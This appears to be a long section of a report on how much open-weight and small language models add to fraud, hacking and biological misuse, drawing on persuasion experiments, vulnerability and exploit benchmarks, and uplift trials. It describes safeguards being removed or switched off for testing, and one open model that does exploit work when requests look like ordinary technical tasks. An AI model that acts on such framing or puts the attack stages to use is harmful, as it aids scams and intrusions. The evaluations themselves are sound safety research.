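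One of the experiments was fairly close to a scam, since it tested whether a stranger in a chat could get people to give away money. Participants could give any share of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. People who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more than people who had chatted about something neutral, and those who talked to Claude gave about 21 pence more than the neutral group. Because the charity was real and the sums were tiny, the result may be weak evidence of whether a model could scam people out of their life savings.

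These experiments used only hosted models from leading developers, so the results don't show what a small open model can do. They are evidence, though, that extra ability still helps once a model can write a decent message.

The models' advantage came largely from speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models' replies to human length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

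A small model also writes quickly, and inaccurate claims don't hinder a fraudster, but speed alone does not seem to be enough. In the 2025 study, Llama 3.1 8B without the reward model moved opinions by about 6 points, roughly half as much as the hosted models did in 2026. This comparison is only rough because the two studies used different issues and instructions.

The models' effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. This is a serious problem for an influence operation that wants to change how people vote next year, but it hardly matters to a fraudster, who only needs the victim to believe the story until the payment goes through.

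Researchers have tested small open models on only some of the work involved:

| Task | Models behind the evidence | Evidence on small open models |
|---|---|---|
| One political message | 24 models, large and small | the best came close to the 2024 frontier |
| A short political conversation | 19 models, including Llama 3.1 8B | weaker, unless a reward model chose the replies |
| Rewriting news articles | probably Llama 3 8B, in CopyCop's real use | good enough to publish, with few readers |
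| A phishing email | GPT-4, Claude and other models from large developers | none from these trials |
| Asking for money in a chat | Claude Opus 4.6 | none from this experiment |

The table does not include romance and investment scams, which can involve weeks of friendly conversation before the fraudster asks for money. Heiding and Lermen argue that models can keep up such a conversation, but they tested only emails. In the test by Sinha and colleagues, models of this size quickly lost track of a running total, so a small model might also contradict what it told the victim the week before. Software that keeps notes for the model could reduce this problem.

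A small model can also be useful without running the whole conversation. For the fake dating profiles described earlier, a small model suggested replies to paid workers. Labour is often cheap in this business, and some of it is forced. Reuters documented cases in which criminals abducted people, held them in scam compounds in Southeast Asia and forced them to use language models on their targets. A model that could replace these workers would let a gang run far more conversations at once. If only the strongest models can replace them, safeguards on those models could still prevent a lot of fraud.

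Live phone calls could favour small models, because a caller has to answer within a second or so, which leaves little time for the slow reasoning that makes the strongest models better. But the fraudster also needs software that understands speech, produces a convincing voice and handles interruptions. Heiding and Lermen list phone calls and text messages among the methods they did not test.

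## Hacking: which stages older and smaller models can do

Open models small enough to run on a home computer can recognise some serious software flaws when shown the relevant piece of code, but they often mistake safe code for flawed code. In published tests, the open models that turned flaws into working attacks were much larger. The strongest open model that government testers had examined by July 2026 completed a long simulated break-in in one of ten attempts.

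### Five stages of an attack

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it, for instance to take control of a computer. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, argues that finding and exploiting vulnerabilities takes several different skills, and that a model can be good at one and poor at the next. Stanislav Fort founded AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix vulnerabilities. His list of tasks includes writing fixes, which attackers don't need, and stops before the break-in itself. With those two changes, there are five stages:

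1. Scanning a codebase, which may have hundreds of thousands of files, for parts worth examining.
2. Spotting what is wrong with a particular piece of code.
3. Sorting real vulnerabilities from false alarms.
4. Building an exploit that works.
5. Running an intrusion, which means moving through a network step by step towards the data or machine the attacker wants.

Many attackers can skip the first three stages. Software makers publish details of the flaws they fix, and many organisations are slow to install the fixes, so a criminal can look for victims who are still exposed. Some of the flaws the Addis Ababa hacker exploited had been published this way. The early stages matter more to attackers targeting well-maintained systems, and to defenders, who search for the same flaws to fix them.

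### Spotting a flaw in the right piece of code

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. Outsiders could check very few of these claims, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published *Mythos Preview*, and the company could not responsibly describe them. The dispute that followed centred on two flaws it did describe in free operating systems, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

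AISLE gave eight cheap models, six of them open-weight, the single function that contained the FreeBSD flaw, with some background on where the function's input comes from. All eight detected the flaw and rated it as serious. The smallest was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has 3.6 billion active parameters. Stored at 4 bits each, its roughly 20 billion total parameters take up about 10 gigabytes, so the model fits on a good home graphics card.

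The OpenBSD flaw is subtler, and the same eight models did much worse on it, even though the prompt hinted at the kind of arithmetic to consider. Only gpt-oss-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, worked out the whole problem. Kimi K2 worked out most of it, and gpt-oss-20b missed it. Qwen3 32B classified the OpenBSD code as robust, although it had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly.

Fort concludes that "the moat is the system, not the model", meaning that a security company's advantage comes from its scaffold and expertise. AISLE offers both, but Fort did publish the full transcripts. The models were given only the relevant code, so he treats their results as an upper bound on what they would manage in a real search. The test is good evidence that small open models can do the second stage for a simple flaw, but it can't show that they would have found the relevant code themselves.

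### Searching a whole file

Ten days after the Mythos announcement, Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) reported a harder version of the test. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, gave five models the whole file containing each flaw and a plain instruction to find the vulnerability. Three were flagship hosted models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Semgrep counts the other two, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus, as open-source. Each model had eight tries at each flaw.

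The models put the right function first and explained at least part of the flaw in only three of the 80 tries. GPT-5.4 did so twice on FreeBSD and Qwen 3.6-plus once on OpenBSD. The models did much better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then partly explained the flaw in all eight tries, and Qwen in six. Gemini named the right function every time, but it had been shown only that function and didn't explain the problem. DeepSeek R1 described the OpenBSD flaw correctly in one try but then concluded that the code was safe.

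Semgrep's test shows that asking a model once to look through a file is a poor way to find a subtle flaw. It gives little evidence about whether open models are worse than hosted ones at this stage, because the hosted flagships failed too. Semgrep also did not test Mythos under the same conditions. Anthropic, by contrast, used a scaffold that ranked files by how promising they looked and let the model run code to test suspected flaws. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that a similar scaffold produced useful results with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which were among the models that did badly in Semgrep's test.

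The scoring was also strict. On the FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 named the right function in seven of eight tries, but Semgrep didn't count these as successes because the model reported a different problem first. An attacker could read past the first item on the list. Semgrep also found that models did better when conventional software first picked out the code worth examining. It sells software of that kind and acknowledges this commercial interest.

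### AISLE's scan from scratch

AISLE had already replied to earlier critics, who said that it had shown its models where to look. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scaffold called nano-analyzer that examines every file in a codebase separately. A cheap model first writes a short security briefing on the file. The model then uses the briefing to look for flaws, and reviews each suspected flaw several times, searching the rest of the codebase for evidence against it. The scaffold never runs the code.

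With this help, gpt-oss-120b found the FreeBSD flaw in the full 1,653-line file in all three runs, gpt-oss-20b in two and Qwen3 32B in one. GPT-5.4 also found it every time, up from two of eight tries in Semgrep's test. The scaffold probably explains much of that improvement, though Fort used a looser criterion that didn't require the flaw to come first.

AISLE then scanned the core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, in 10 hours. That weekend's scans and tests cost under $100 in total. Hundreds of suspected flaws remained after the automatic review. AISLE's staff examined the 30 to 40 most promising, with help from AI coding assistants, and some were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the project's security team was investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years.

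This answers the criticism, but only partly for open models. The full scan used GPT-5.4-nano, a small closed model. Fort tested open models only on files that he already knew contained a flaw, and gpt-oss-20b found the 26-year-old bug in all three runs. He reasons that a full scan would give the same result because the scaffold treats each file separately. That is fair for spotting the flaw, but someone would still have to pick it out from the false alarms the open model would produce on the other 35,000 files.

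In AISLE's tests, nano-analyzer reliably detected only a handful of 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AISLE does not report using the new scaffold to look for the OpenBSD flaw, the harder of the two Mythos flaws.

### Why false alarms matter

After AISLE's first post, a reader gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated the check three times with each of several models, and later ran some of them through nano-analyzer. All the models in the table had found the flaw in the original function every time.

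| Open model | Runs without the false alarm, function only | Runs without the false alarm, nano-analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 3 | not tested |

The result for gpt-oss-20b makes its earlier success much less impressive, since a program that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored just as well on both versions. The model did, however, correctly explain the flaw in the original. The repeated reviews in nano-analyzer removed the false alarm, but Fort counted only alarms about this flaw, so the model may have raised other alarms in the same file.

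In a large codebase, even a low rate of false alarms swamps the real findings. Suppose 20 of FreeBSD's 35,000 files contain a serious flaw, and a model catches all 20 but wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

34,980 × 0.02 ≈ 700 false alarms

Only 20 of about 720 alarms, or 3%, would be real. A volunteer maintainer could not check them all. Curl, another widely used open-source project, ended its reward scheme for bug reports after worthless ones overwhelmed it. An attacker is better placed because they need only one flaw and can discard any they can't exploit. A model that can build exploits therefore also makes false alarms less of a problem.

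False alarms were common when Forescout, a network-security company, asked eight models from 2026 to find critical flaws in an old version of OpenNDS, the software behind many Wi-Fi login pages. It ran each model five times. Among the open models, DeepSeek V3.2 found a real one once, while Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 produced only false alarms in all 20 of their runs. The hosted models were not reliable either. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in three of its five runs, Gemini 3 Pro in one and GPT-5.3-Codex in none. The open models are large and had a terminal and analysis tools, so a laptop model would probably do no better without a more specialised scaffold.

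### How far a scaffold closes the gap

A fair test of a scaffold would keep it the same and change only the model. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini did this in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, using the scaffold their company, Hacktron, uses to look for security flaws. They tested the models on Fider, a small web app for collecting user feedback. Its maintainers had recently fixed 15 flaws, seven of them of high or critical severity. The fixes all came after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.

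| Model | Scaffold | Flaws found, of 15 | Serious flaws found, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Hacktron | 11 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Hacktron | 11 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Hacktron | 9 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 (open) | Hacktron | 8 | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | Hacktron | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 7 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | Hacktron | 6 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 (open) | Hacktron | 6 | 4 |
| Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 5 | 4 |
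| MiniMax M3 (open) | Hacktron | 3 | 2 |

DeepSeek V4 in Hacktron's scaffold found one more flaw than GPT-5.5 did in Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent. A good scaffold can therefore make up for a weaker model. But it helps stronger models too, and GPT-5.5 still found three more flaws than DeepSeek V4 when both used Hacktron's scaffold. One critical flaw let a stranger take over an account without logging in, and only two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, found it. Pedhapati and colleagues accept that no scaffold helps a model find a flaw that is beyond its abilities.

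Hacktron has an interest in showing that scaffolds matter. It did not report the number of false alarms, and it appears to have run each model only once. It could not explain why Opus 4.8 did worse than the older and cheaper Sonnet 4.6, although it suspects that Anthropic's safeguards interfered. If so, the open models looked strong partly because no such safeguards hindered them, and an attacker using them would have the same advantage.

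A more complex scaffold can also require a more capable model. Niels Provos, the engineer who added the flawed OpenBSD code in 1998, built one in which a lead model keeps a journal of the investigation and decides which specialised agent to run next. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports that Provos replaced Anthropic's models with the open model GLM-5.1, which found an 18-year-old flaw in a widely used software library without his guidance. GLM-5.1 needed about 27 million tokens per investigation, compared with about 10 million for Opus or Sonnet. A smaller Qwen model could not run the workflow.

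Small models seem to need a scaffold that gives them very little to do at once. AISLE's scaffold shows each model one file and uses ordinary software to make most decisions. Even so, Fort had to write a lot of extra code to interpret GPT-5.4-nano's answers because the model could not reliably follow a simple output format.

Web apps may be easier targets than operating systems. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* reports that GLM-5.2 with a basic scaffold beat a leading coding agent at finding one common type of web flaw. In Include Security's *Web App Pentesting in the AI Era* (2026), a tester at the security consultancy reports from his own work that both large and small models were useful in reviews of web apps. A modest model may therefore be enough to find a way into the many small websites that nobody audits.

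### From a flaw to a working exploit

Models differ much more clearly in their ability to write exploits. AISLE asked its cheap models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but did not have them build anything. Their answers were plausible, but none found the inventive step Mythos had used to get around a size limit. Cloudflare, which had early access to Mythos, found that other frontier models discovered many of the same flaws but stopped before combining them into an attack. Smaller open models had little chance of completing this step if frontier hosted models struggled with it.

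Forescout ran the same four exercises in 2025 and 2026, which provides a rare direct comparison of older and newer open models. Two of the exercises required the model to find a flaw in a short program, and two required it to write a working exploit.

| Open model | Year of test | Flaws spotted, of 2 | Easier exploit | Harder exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2025 | 0 | failed | not attempted |
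| DeepSeek R1 distilled, 32 billion parameters, uncensored | 2025 | 0 | failed | not attempted |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2026 | 2 | failed | not attempted |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 2 | failed | not attempted |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2026 | 2 | failed | not attempted |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 2 | worked | failed |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 2 | worked | worked |

The two older models, also the smallest in the table, failed even to spot the flaws. The newer models that failed to build the easier exploit could crash the program but not take control of it. Part of the improvement may come from the setup, since in 2026 the models worked as agents with a terminal, while in 2025 a researcher relayed messages in a chat. Newer models may also have seen solutions in their training data, because the exploit exercises came from a public hacking game.

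ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is much harder. It covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. CAISI explains that the model gets the vulnerable version and the fix, so it doesn't have to find the flaw. For each vulnerability, the model tries to reach 16 milestones, from triggering the flaw to running arbitrary code on the target. The score is the share of all milestones it reaches.

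UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July 2026, just before Moonshot published its weights. The table gives the exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, along with results from The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range described earlier.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Full code execution | Average progress on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
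| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 steps of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 0 of 41 | step 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 0 of 41 | step 11 |

K3 reached nearly a third of the milestones but never the last one, which matters most to an attacker. Zero successes in 41 tasks does not prove that the model can't do it, however. A model with a 7% chance of success on each task would still fail all 41 about 5% of the time:

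0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05

The US scores also represent ability that most attackers can't easily get, because UK AISI / CAISI switched off the safeguards around the US models to measure their full ability. By contrast, K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from working on exploits. In CAISI's earlier tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. An attacker therefore wouldn't need to tamper with it, as long as the request looked like ordinary technical work.

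In CAISI's assessment two weeks before the joint report, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Its score in the joint report was 24.4%, and neither report explains the change. Chance would not usually produce a three-point difference, so the testers may have changed some setting. Two publicly available models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored 38.1% and 40.7% in the first assessment. K3's 32.2% doesn't look far behind them, but the unexplained difference in GLM-5.2's scores makes comparisons between the reports unreliable.

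K3 failed to achieve full code execution, but GLM-5.3, a later open model, produced complete exploits in the Anthropic tests described earlier. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. The Anthropic tests may not be directly comparable with the joint assessment, but they suggest that the best open models became capable of full code execution in the summer of 2026. Smaller models have shown no similar ability in the published tests.

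### Running a whole intrusion

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. By then, four publicly available hosted models had also completed all the steps, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten runs.

The 32 steps probably aren't equally hard. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A fairly small improvement at each step would bring K3 level with the best hosted models if the steps were independent and equally hard, but a model that gets stuck at one step won't gain much from being slightly more reliable at the others.

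AISI also compared models on 70 short tasks, each testing a specific hacking skill. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on these but only matched the older Opus 4.5 on the cyber range. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. The open models therefore lagged further behind closed models on long attacks than on single steps, as one would expect if small errors add up. AISI can't tell whether they stalled because they lacked a hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. It regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than short tasks.

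Opus 4.5 is also the model the Addis Ababa hacker used for most of his work. GLM-5.2 is therefore a plausible substitute, at least by June 2026, though nobody has tested it on the same targets.

Price is unlikely to stop an attacker who wants to keep trying. AISI estimates that a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If K3 succeeds once in ten tries and its tries are independent, ten tries give it a 65% chance of at least one success. But the range is a simulated network with no defenders or security software, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, and the designers deliberately built in a route to the goal. UK AISI / CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it a way in.

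AISI's results may slightly understate what the open models can do, because AISI made no special effort to elicit their full capabilities. A skilled hacker could adapt the scaffold to one model and take over whenever the model got stuck. At this stage, that help probably matters more than a few extra points on a benchmark, because someone who can get the model past the step where it stalls may not need it to do the rest alone.

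### Criminals' use of open models

Forescout's review of underground forums suggests that criminals have noticed the improvement. Advertisements for chatbots built for crime have almost disappeared, and people who ask for WormGPT are told to use commercial services or open models on their own machines instead. Experienced members who used to be sceptical now teach newcomers to use AI. Commercial models remain popular, however, and Claude has been a favourite since mid-2025. The forums show what hackers recommend, which may differ from what works.

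Attackers have also built open models into their software. The attack tool that Symantec's decoy caught, for example, runs on other people's unprotected AI models. Most self-hosted models are open-weight, so the tool presumably has to work with whatever open models it finds, including small and outdated ones. This would make it useful mainly for the simpler parts of an attack, such as choosing targets or suggesting the next step, while conventional hacking tools do the rest. There is less evidence of successful attacks, since the autonomous DeepSeek attacks in the Unit 42 case all failed.

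## What language models add to web search and textbooks in biology

A language model can't do laboratory work itself, and nobody can ethically ask volunteers to build a weapon, so the best evidence comes from trials that give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do on safer tasks that need similar skills. In the largest laboratory trial so far, published in February 2026, novices with the leading models of mid-2025 finished the main tasks about as rarely as novices with only the internet. But the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, and models have helped novices much more in some recent trials of planning and computer work.

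### Differences, ratios and baselines

There are two simple ways to express marginal uplift, the gain from using a model over the best tools available without it. If p₁ is the share of people who succeed with the model and p₀ the share who succeed without it, they are:

difference = p₁ − p₀

ratio = p₁ / p₀

If 10% of people succeed at a task with the internet alone and 18% succeed when they also have a model, the uplift is 8 percentage points, or 1.8 times. The ratio can mislead by itself. A model that raises success from 0.1% to 0.4% quadruples the rate but adds only 3 successes per 1,000 attempts, while one that raises it from 40% to 60% adds 200, although the ratio is just 1.5. The percentage-point difference is closer to what matters for harm, but a difference measured on an easy task is a poor guide to the difference on a task that hardly anyone completes.

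Some studies compare the odds of success, p / (1 − p), instead. A rise from 40% to 60% takes the odds from 0.67 to 1.5, an odds ratio of 2.25. The odds ratio is close to the ordinary ratio when success is rare, but it always makes the effect look at least a little larger.

All of these numbers depend on what the comparison group has. In this invented example, 18% of people succeed with the internet and the newest model:

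| What the comparison group has | Its success rate | Uplift from the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| only their own knowledge | 2% | 16 points, or 9 times |
| the internet | 10% | 8 points, or 1.8 times |
| the internet and an older open model | 15% | 3 points, or 1.2 times |

The newest model makes success nine times as likely or only 1.2 times as likely, depending on the baseline. Trials usually use the internet as the baseline because almost everyone has it. The last row is more relevant for judging what safeguards on the newest model can prevent, because the older open model already adds 5 points over the internet and remains available.

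### Six steps for assessing what open models add

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this kind of comparison into a framework for open-weight models. They borrowed from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats, and proposed six steps for each misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
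2. Establish how much risk there would be without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend against the added risk.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then checked seven earlier studies of misuse, including one on biology, and found that six had not fully covered the steps. They argued that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models increase the risk, but did not claim that the studies were wrong.

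The framework helps explain why people disagreed about biology. One group of researchers showed that open models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, while another pointed out that it was already online. Both were right, but the first group had shown only that a model had the knowledge, which doesn't establish step 4. Steps 3 and 5 also matter because some defences work whatever model an attacker uses. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders.

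Conclusions reached with the framework can go out of date. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws. The same assessment today would have to consider models that find such flaws and build working exploits. The framework also leaves out the benefits of releasing a model, so it can't settle by itself whether a developer should release it.

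### The first trials, with models from 2023

Early trials found no clear uplift. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study by the research institute RAND, 12 teams of three researchers posed as attackers and planned a biological attack. Each person could spend up to 80 hours on it over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023.

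Experts rated each plan from 1 to 9 for biological feasibility and again for operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings with a geometric mean, which lowers the score of a plan that is weak in either respect. A plan rated 9 and 1 would score √(9 × 1) = 3, rather than the 5 an ordinary average would give. Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52 and teams with a model averaged 3.30, and no plan was good enough to carry out.

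With so few teams, the comparison is imprecise. The test statistic that Mouton and colleagues report implies a 95% range from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Differences between teams mattered more than access to a model. The highest score, 5.24, went to an additional team whose members were skilled with language models but had no background in biology or operations. The team got its biology mainly from reading published papers carefully, and it didn't rely on the model for its main tactics either. Its score is probably somewhat too high, because the team missed the formal review that lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

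One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to Google. The trial may therefore understate how much that model could have helped without safeguards, which an attacker can remove from an open model. However, the other model answered more readily, and the teams that used it scored slightly lower.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested more people on shorter tasks. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, typically spending 20 to 30 minutes on each stage. With GPT-4, accuracy on a 10-point scale was 0.88 points higher among the experts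 and 0.25 points higher among the students.

OpenAI reported that these gains were not statistically significant, but that result depended on correcting for the number of comparisons it had made. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance, so the correction sets a stricter standard for each. With 20 comparisons, for example, it would lower the usual 5% cut-off to 0.25%. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. Walsh (2024) reports that critics objected to the correction. The objection was reasonable, because missing a real effect is worse than a false alarm in a trial meant to give early warning. OpenAI made a similar argument about the limits of significance tests.

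The difference between experts and students is also hard to interpret because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI gave the experts a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards. The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, or because their version did not refuse to answer.

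### Planning with Claude in 2025

Planning trials with newer models have shown clearer uplift. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to plans written with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, and found far fewer critical failures in them.

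The trials were small, with groups of 8 to 10 people and grading by the consultancy Deloitte, according to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). Writing a plan is also much easier than producing what it describes, as Anthropic accepts. Even so, the contrast with RAND's result suggests that models improved a good deal at planning between 2023 and 2025. This conclusion is only tentative because Anthropic and RAND developed their tasks and scoring separately.

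Anthropic also took the unusual step of comparing its new model with older ones. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*) that Opus 4 produced significantly better results than both Google search and earlier models. If so, an older model was not a full substitute for a newer one at this task. But the older models were presumably earlier versions of Claude rather than open models, and they may still have given people a useful advantage over the internet.

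Developers of open models have published much less. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trials from DeepSeek, Meta or Zhipu, all of which release open-weight models. It also listed none from OpenAI, despite OpenAI's study with GPT-4, so it was apparently counting only trials of recent models.

### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help people do real laboratory work. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told them what each task should achieve but not how to do it, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that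 included irrelevant ones.

The tasks together modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

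The models in the trial ran without their safety classifiers. Attackers can also run open models without classifiers, so this makes the trial more informative about open models. However, the models in the trial presumably still had their refusal training.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 |
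| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Completed the cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |

Hong and colleagues chose completion of the core tasks as the main outcome in advance, and models made no detectable difference to it. The 95% range for the ratio comparing people with and without models runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a large disadvantage or a large benefit. The best evidence that models helped came from the cell-growing task. People with models finished it about six days sooner, and the difference in success was statistically significant among those who attended regularly.

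Models also seemed to help people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the group with models reached 21 of them. This matters for misuse because someone who gets further in eight weeks might finish with more time.

Hong and colleagues then combined results across tasks and estimated that models would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance that models helped at all at about 86%. This is probably the best single estimate of laboratory uplift, but they planned the analysis only after seeing how few people had finished.

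The same statistical model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, compared with 1.4 for each task. If the tasks were independent, the ratio for completing all three would be 1.4³ ≈ 2.7. It may be lower because people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed at the others, with or without AI.

### What a trial of this size could miss

Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models, but the actual rates were near 6%. A separate survey of subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the planned gap. The low completion rates made the trial much less sensitive.

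They calculated how often a trial like theirs would detect an odds ratio of 2 or 3. Starting from the internet group's 6.6%, these correspond to the following success rates:

| True success rate with models | Ratio to 6.6% | Chance of detecting it | Chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.3% | 1.9 | 36% | 64% |
| 17.4% | 2.7 | 73% | 27% |

Even if the true effect of models were close to a doubling of the completion rate, the trial would have had nearly a two-in-three chance of missing it. By a standard approximation, a trial of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the true rate with models were roughly 20%, three times the internet group's. For the same chance of detecting an exact doubling, the trial would need about 250 people per group, or 500 in all.

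The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, such as making them five times as likely to finish. It gives little evidence against a doubling, which is roughly what the forecasters had predicted. It also measures the average effect, so a few unusually capable people might have gained much more than the rest. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of such a group, but they could look for one only in the cell-growing task.

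### Larger gains on a computer

Novices gain much more from models when they can do the whole task on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the most demanding. Ten participants had no science background and switched between using models and using only the internet. Another 47 had a science and programming background, and each worked either with models or with only the internet.

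Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.5 times. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, so readers can't compare it directly with the 1.42 from the laboratory trial. Most of the models in both studies were from the same generation, so model quality is unlikely to explain the gap. The kind of work is a more plausible explanation, because a model can fully answer a problem on a screen, while a person in a laboratory still has to carry the answer out. The scores also measure different things.

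Novices with language models outscored experts without them on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. On one virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts scored 22.2%, and novices with only the internet scored 5.1%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this doesn't show that the novices had become as capable as trained virologists.

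In one set of problems, models gave no advantage. Everyone received the key scientific paper in advance, and people with only the internet scored 58.2%, slightly higher than the 53.4% scored by people with models. Zhang and colleagues think the paper provided much of the help that a model would otherwise have given. If they are right, this result is an example of uplift shrinking as the baseline improves, but they also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

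The models often scored higher on their own than novices did with their help. Many participants evidently failed to get the models' best answers or rejected correct ones. An existing model could therefore become more useful to a novice without any change in its weights, as people gain experience or someone builds better software around it.

Safeguards appear to have made little difference. About 90% of the people with access to models did not report any trouble with safeguards, although some might have met a refusal without mentioning it. An attacker in mid-2025 may therefore have had little need for an open model on tasks like these.

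### Whether hands-on skill is the bottleneck

Many biologists think that a lack of information is not what stops people from making biological weapons. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. People usually learn these skills from a teacher, over months of mistakes. If a lack of these skills is the main obstacle, even a model that contains more information than any textbook won't help a novice much.

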